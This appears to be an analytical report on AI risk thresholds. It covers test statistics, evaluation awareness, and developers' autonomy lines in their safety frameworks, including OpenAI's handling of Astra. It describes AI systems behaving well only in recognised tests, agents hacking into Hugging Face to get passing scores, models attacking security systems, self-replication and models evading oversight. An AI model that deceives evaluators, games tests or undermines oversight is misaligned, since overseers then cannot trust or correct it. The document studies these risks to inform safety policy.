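ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in capability, but the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals. The guards and patrols in some games also follow these rules, whereas a security team can change its methods when it notices an intruder. AI's performance on real work can also improve more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Naam found that the length of the research tasks AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's plot had predicted.

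To find a point where danger starts rising faster, researchers have to measure something closer to harm, such as how often agents exceed their permissions or how long it takes to remove them. They also have to account for how much people use the agents. If serious incidents rise from 4 to 40 in a year while companies run ten times as many agents, the rate per agent hasn't changed. Society is in more danger, but not because the agents passed a threshold in planning ability.

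Researchers would then have to hold defences fixed, for example by testing an old and a new model against the same security team with the same monitoring tools. If the new model does far more damage despite scoring only slightly higher on planning tasks, that would be evidence for a threshold. If the damage done by the two models differs only after a company removes its approval steps, the company's decision caused the difference.

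### How little a clean record proves

Nobody can measure how often catastrophes happen by causing them repeatedly, and even if someone could, the rates that matter might be too low to distinguish the two views. At an ability of 40, the S-shaped curve introduced earlier gives a yearly risk of 0.07%, while the step curve gives zero. Each year happens only once, but even if you could replay one 300 times, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in any replay would be 82% on the S-shaped curve and 100% on the step curve.

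Tests of agents have a similar limit. If an agent misbehaves in a share q of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n on the rates still reasonably compatible with a clean record. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a company running 30,000 agents would expect about 300 of them to misbehave. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

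This calculation also assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as in real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Such a model could behave well only in tests, either to deceive people or because training made it careful in situations that look like tests.

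More capable models may recognise tests more often, which could hide a rise in danger. Suppose three successive models misbehave in 1%, 2% and 4% of real runs. They recognise 50%, 80% and 95% of tests, and never misbehave in a test they recognise. If they treat the remaining tests like real runs, they will misbehave in 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.2% of all tests.

| Model | Misbehaves in real use | Recognises a test | Misbehaves in tests |
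| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Second | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Third | 4% | 95% | 0.2% |

The models become four times as dangerous while the test results improve. Researchers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work, and compare the results with what monitors find in actual use. Reading a model's reasoning also helps if the model writes down what it suspects.

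Near misses provide more data than catastrophes because they are more common, but they aren't always smaller versions of the same event. An airport that records every bird strike learns little about hijackings. Similarly, agents that broke into Hugging Face to get a passing score provide some evidence about cheating and companies' defences, but less about an agent that pursues lasting power. Companies also record more near misses when they look harder for them, and can lower the count by training away visible mistakes while the more serious danger remains.

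### Radiation as a comparison

Scientists have argued for decades about whether very low doses of radiation are harmless. Studies of atomic bomb survivors from Hiroshima and Nagasaki show that high doses cause cancer. Under the *linear no-threshold* model, risk falls in proportion to the dose and reaches zero only at zero dose. Critics point out that cells can repair damaged DNA, so there may be a dose below which radiation does no harm. In 2005 the French Academies of Sciences and Medicine doubted that the model was valid at low doses, but in 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence was consistent with it.

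The dispute has lasted because low doses of radiation would cause so few cancers. A dose of 100 millisieverts, about 30 to 50 years of natural background radiation, adds roughly half a percentage point to the lifetime risk of dying from cancer. If about 20% of people die from cancer anyway, a study would need around 100,000 exposed and 100,000 unexposed people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 10 millisieverts, the expected difference is ten times smaller, and the study would need 100 times as many people, or about ten million in each group.

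A threshold is harder to test for in AI risk than in radiation. Radiation scientists can measure the dose and compare many people who did or didn't get cancer, but AI risk researchers have no agreed scale of planning ability and only one civilisation to observe. Radiation regulators generally assume, without waiting for proof, that risk rises in proportion to dose, which is cautious if low doses are in fact safe. The same assumption could be reckless for AI, because it would underestimate how much risk rises at a threshold.

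Experiments on the proposed mechanisms are more promising than waiting for statistics on catastrophes. For each experiment, researchers can say in advance which results would count for or against a critical point. A negative result would apply only to the models and defences tested.

| Proposed critical point | What to measure | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
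| Agents pay for their own copies | Further copies per copy, in sealed networks with realistic prices and active defenders | The inverse of the average chain length falls steadily towards zero, and chains keep growing beyond that point | The inverse levels off well above zero while models keep improving |
| AI research sustains its own acceleration | Further improvement that each 1% improvement leads to, with staff and hardware held fixed | The figure passes 1%, and each doubling of software quality then takes less time than the last | The figure levels off below 1% as AI takes over more of the work |
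| The last person leaves AI research | Speed of research teams that get different, randomly chosen amounts of human help | Most of the speed-up comes from removing the last bit of human help | Speed rises gradually, and the last step adds little |
| Agents repair errors faster than the errors spread | New errors that each error causes, over many runs of the same long task | A slight improvement in repair makes runs many times longer | Runs lengthen only in proportion to the improvement |
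| An agent turns on its overseers | Share of runs with an attack at different odds of success, in tests the agent doesn't recognise | Attacks are almost absent below certain odds and common above them | Attacks become gradually more common as the odds improve, or never happen |
| Nobody can stop an agent | Time that security teams need to remove a planted rogue deployment | Removal time rises from days to never after a small gain in ability, against the same defences | Removal time rises slowly from one model to the next |
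| Society can no longer repair the damage | Recovery time after shocks of similar size | Recoveries take longer and longer, until one never finishes | Recovery times stay the same while AI systems do more damage |

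## Where do AI developers draw their autonomy lines, and what do the lines claim?

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that link levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. Most include a line for how much a model can do on its own. All such lines are decision thresholds, because people chose them to trigger an action. Some developers also justify a line by claiming that something abrupt happens near it.

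### From replication to AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded "model autonomy" in four levels. At the low level, a model takes single actions when told to. At medium, it can reliably string actions together and obtain resources, for example by renting a server or completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr. Simple, well-specified coding tasks also count as medium. At high, it can do open-ended machine-learning work on a company's real code that would be a significant step towards improving itself.

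A model reaches OpenAI's critical level if it can survive and copy itself at a profit in the outside world with minimal instructions, get its own files out past existing security, or do AI research without human help. OpenAI's example of such research was finding and confirming a way to get the same result with half the computing power. OpenAI promised not to release a model rated above medium, and not to keep developing one rated above high, with both ratings based on the risk that remained after safeguards.

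Anthropic also drew a line at replication in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023). A model that passed half of a set of lab tasks testing for early signs of replication would need stricter security and release controls. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) had an autonomy level for models that could obtain resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

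Within a year of that, all three companies had dropped replication as a trigger. Anthropic was the first, in October 2024. It replaced its replication line with a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, and added a new line for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2025 Google DeepMind, which already had lines for AI research, replaced its autonomy level with two levels of *instrumental reasoning*, which concern how well a model understands its own situation and gets around oversight.

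OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published two months later, split model autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement got its own lines, which trigger safeguards. Long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a many-step task such as a cyberattack without human direction, and autonomous replication and adaptation became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has set no levels for.

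Developers have kept changing their frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels in September 2025, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements, which described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

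Scientists have also proposed lines. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, published a framework that pairs each red line with a yellow one for early warning. In their first tests, some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication, but none crossed the red one.

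| Date | Who drew the line | Where the line is | What reaching it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Passes half of a set of tasks showing early signs of replication in the lab | Stricter security and controls on release |
| December 2023 | OpenAI (Critical) | Survives and replicates at a profit, or gets its files out past existing security, or does AI research fully autonomously | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to High |
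| March 2024 | Scientists in Beijing | Can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Nothing specific, since no AI system should cross it |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Obtains resources and uses them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware | A plan for how to respond |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Fully automates an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically speeds up progress | Stronger security and extra safety assurances |
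| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that the company can't rule out serious loss of control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI (High) | Helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Stronger security |
| April 2025 | OpenAI (Critical) | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
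| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A yellow line for early warning and a red one for intolerable risk | Stronger safeguards at yellow, suspension at red |
| 2026 | Anthropic | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Certain safeguards should be ready by then |

### What happens at the line?

In 2023, OpenAI gave a reason for each of its four levels. At the high level, a model could speed up AI research, but its improvements might be "bounded or evolutionary rather than revolutionary". At the critical level, OpenAI thought fully autonomous research could set off an intelligence explosion. This implies a threshold between the two levels, but OpenAI called its levels speculative and cited no measurement that placed the threshold there.

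The wording of these lines also doesn't match the conditions for runaway copying or research. OpenAI's 2023 line comes fairly close for copying, because a copy that makes no profit can't pay for another. Anthropic's doesn't, because a model could pass half of a set of laboratory tasks without earning any money.

For AI research, let r be the further improvement that each improvement directly leads to. By the earlier formula for chains that die out, an r of only 0.5 is enough to double the pace of progress, which is Anthropic's line, and 0.8 is enough for OpenAI's line, a fivefold pace. A company could reach either line and stay there without an explosion. The true r at OpenAI's line could be even lower, because OpenAI compares progress with the 2024 pace, and some of the speed-up since then comes from extra staff and hardware. Both lines therefore work better as warnings than as markers of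 the critical point.

Since 2025, OpenAI has used "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing risks, and "Critical" for those that bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. But a new kind of harm can start out rare. A town that opens its first airfield faces a new risk of plane crashes, but with one flight a week, its residents are barely less safe than before.

Google DeepMind's two levels of instrumental reasoning depend on the overseers as well as the model. A model reaches the first level if the company can't rule out that, without additional safeguards, the model would seriously undermine human control. It reaches the second if the company still can't rule this out when automated monitors read the model's reasoning. Better monitors can therefore keep a model below the second level.

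### Useful lines without critical points

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky calls an ability a *tripwire* if it could bring serious catastrophic risk and should therefore trigger strong, possibly costly safeguards. He wants each tripwire to come with a plausible account of how the harm would happen and a description precise enough to guide tests. He doesn't require risk to rise abruptly at the tripwire. Similarly, a smoke alarm is useful because it goes off while people can still leave, even though slightly thinner smoke is nearly as bad.

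Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), distinguish thresholds set by a model's abilities from thresholds set by the risk it poses. A risk threshold might be a rule that a model must not raise the yearly probability of a given amount of damage by more than one percentage point. Risk thresholds are more principled, since risk is what people care about, but risk is much harder to measure than ability. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

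The invented risk curves from the beginning show why the order matters. A company that first chooses a capability threshold of 50 accepts a yearly risk of 5%, 0.76% or zero, depending on the curve, without knowing which. The developers give no figure for the risk they accept at any of the autonomy lines in the table.

### Scales of permitted autonomy

Other scales measure how much users let an agent do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

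| User's role | How the work is divided | Booking a trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The user makes the decisions and the agent acts on request | You ask for a list of flights and choose one |
| Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work | You choose the flights while the agent looks for hotels |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views | The agent plans the trip and asks if you'd mind a stopover |
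| Approver | The agent asks only before risky steps or steps agreed in advance | The agent asks only before it pays |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can watch it and switch it off | The agent books the whole trip unless you stop it |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that designers make separately from how capable the agent is. A brilliant agent can work for an operator who approves every step, and a poor one can run unsupervised and book a hotel in the wrong country. (Anthropic's levels of automation, from AL0 to AL5, measure something else again, namely how much of its research AI actually does.)

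In 2023, OpenAI's autonomy ratings covered both what a model could do and what safeguards allowed it to do. In its made-up example, a model was rated medium before safeguards because it could carry out a series of actions and obtain resources. After safeguards it was rated low, because it could take only single actions, and only when told to.

A company can remove such restrictions in an afternoon, and a thief who steals the model's files may not face them at all. That's a good reason to base security on what a model could do without them. The permission scale may be more informative about everyday harm, because an agent that asks before it pays can't spend your savings by mistake.

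### How far below the danger should a line be?

A developer that suspects danger at some level of ability must draw its line below that level, because models keep improving between tests. If ability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six, ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. A model just under the line on test day could be 2.8 times as capable by the next test, so the line must be at 1/2.8, or about 35%, of the suspected danger level. For a suspected danger level of a 100-hour time horizon, the line should be at about 35 hours.

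This assumes that the safeguards are ready when the alarm goes off. If the developer starts building them only then, the building time counts too:

line ÷ danger level = 2^(−(test interval + building time)/doubling time)

| Months between tests | Months to build safeguards | Line, if ability doubles every 4 months | Line, if ability doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 59% | 74% |
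| 6 | 0 | 35% | 55% |
| 12 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| 6 | 6 | 13% | 30% |
| 6 | 18 | 1.6% | 9% |

If a defence takes 18 months to build and danger begins at a horizon of 100 hours, the line would have to be at about an hour and a half. GPT-5 passed that level in 2025. Developers therefore have to start building slow defences before any model looks dangerous. The line also needs a further margin for measurement error. If the true horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, the 35% falls to 15%.

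Developers have often set their test intervals by *effective computing power*, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test whenever it more than doubled, and Anthropic whenever it rose fourfold. Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase in 2024. If ability grew in proportion to effective computing power, the lines would need to be at about 50%, 25% and 17% of the danger level, but nobody knows whether it does. (The companies also planned tests at other times, for instance to catch improvements made after the main training run.)

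The calculation is the same whether risk jumps at the danger level or merely becomes intolerable there, but it assumes steady progress. A jump like the apparent one from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would use up most of a six-month margin in less than three months.

### What OpenAI did at a Critical line

The first test of a Critical line came in August 2026, in cybersecurity. The line is partly about autonomy, because a model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". A model can also reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

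On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the line. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

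OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated version of the benchmark from the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

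OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

So the line affected OpenAI's actions, somewhat to the company's disadvantage. But OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve Astra. Outsiders can't tell how much the company would have done because of the line alone.

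It's also unclear whether OpenAI followed its 2025 framework, which required it to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI held back the work that didn't meet the new requirements and continued the rest. It could reply that it didn't rate Astra Critical until 1 September, when it already considered the safeguards sufficient. But if a developer needs 25 days to decide whether a model has crossed a line, the safety margin has to cover those days too. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet on 18 August it still described the update as future work.

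Small changes in wording can decide when a model crosses a line. In 2023, OpenAI's Critical threshold required a model to be able to exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed the scope to many hardened, critical systems. Astra might have stayed below the older line, at least on that condition.

None of this shows that danger jumped at the line. OpenAI had rated Sol High, and Astra was much more capable, so risk could have risen a lot between the two even if it rose gradually.

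OpenAI has since proposed a rule that doesn't depend on an autonomy line. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This suits the continuity view, because each run would be assessed however capable the model is. Developers wouldn't have to guess where the danger starts, though somebody would still have to judge whether the documentation is good enough.

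### Why did replication lose its place?

The companies dropped their replication lines between October 2024 and April 2025, while success on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests was rising steeply. The timing could make it look as if they did so because their models were about to cross those lines.

OpenAI says it tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The threat must be severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decided that self-improvement met these conditions, but that accounts of how replicating agents would cause severe harm weren't mature enough.

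That reason is respectable and resembles Ngo's argument that rogue agents would be poor, hunted and far behind the leading laboratories. Difficulty of measurement would have been a weaker reason, because RepliBench came out the same month, whereas OpenAI hasn't said how to recognise a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

OpenAI's definition makes it hard for replication to qualify again, because it covers only agents that could cause severe harm without using an ability OpenAI already tracks. An agent that steals computing power by hacking would fall under cybersecurity, and one that trains better successors would fall under self-improvement. That leaves mostly agents that buy servers with money they earned or got by fraud.

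Sorting abilities this way avoids double counting, but it could miss some agents. The High line for cybersecurity covers attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in real operations. A small model that spreads across cheap TV boxes with known security holes might do neither. Such an agent is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it could multiply for months without crossing any company's line.

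The change also has a drawback even if Ngo is right about rogue agents. Greenblatt valued replication tests because failing one suggests that a model is still fairly safe. Without these tests, developers have to reach that conclusion by measuring abilities that are harder to test.

The Beijing statement draws a red line at AI replicating without human approval, but it's hard to say whether any system has crossed it, and the statement doesn't name anyone to decide. In the Fudan University experiments, models copied themselves because people told them to, which could count as approval. The cases where a system reportedly copied itself without such an instruction fit the statement's wording better.

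### Who decides when a model has crossed a line?

Critics have complained since 2023 that the lines are too high. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework's first version but wrote that its High line for autonomy and its Critical lines seemed too high, since a mistake at Critical could be fatal.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a more detailed case against the 2025 version. OpenAI's line is crossed only after the company sustains five times the 2024 pace of progress for "several months", and seven months at that rate would contain almost three years of progress at the 2024 pace. The paper also objects that nobody has defined how much progress counts as a generation. In the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside organisation had evaluated.

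The critique proposes that developers stop when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. Independent measurement would be a clear improvement. But two months of work is about 330 hours, roughly 20 times the longest horizon METR could reliably measure until autumn 2026. Under the original post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a commenter agreed that stopping immediately would be ideal but thought people would more readily accept a line set in the future.

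Anthropic's doubled-pace threshold is lower, and the company says it has reached it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

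This shows a weakness in rating models one at a time. Many agents, better tools and several successive models can together speed up a company's research, even if no single model would speed it up enough to cross the line. It also shows that a developer can act on a forecast instead of waiting for the slower evidence that OpenAI's critics worry about.

The forecast is Anthropic's own. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company acknowledged that it hadn't always noticed a significant acceleration right away and might miss one again. It also doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and it was considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work.

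Developers also need to specify what they will do when a model crosses a line. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version didn't specify which safeguards a Critical model would need. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a similar complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly steps the company had taken, including delaying its Mythos model. Those steps are evidence of good intentions, but they don't show what the company will do when a model crosses the next line.

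Developers want flexibility mainly because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Since 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. But each company could then lower its standards a little in response to the others.

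Shared lines would reduce this problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes a series of capability thresholds that developers may pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor their models. The thresholds would be based largely on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity.

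Perplexity falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so these would be decision thresholds with no obvious link to a critical point. They would also be hard to enforce. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs can't easily compare their values and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't capture gains from a better harness, like those on ARC-AGI-3.
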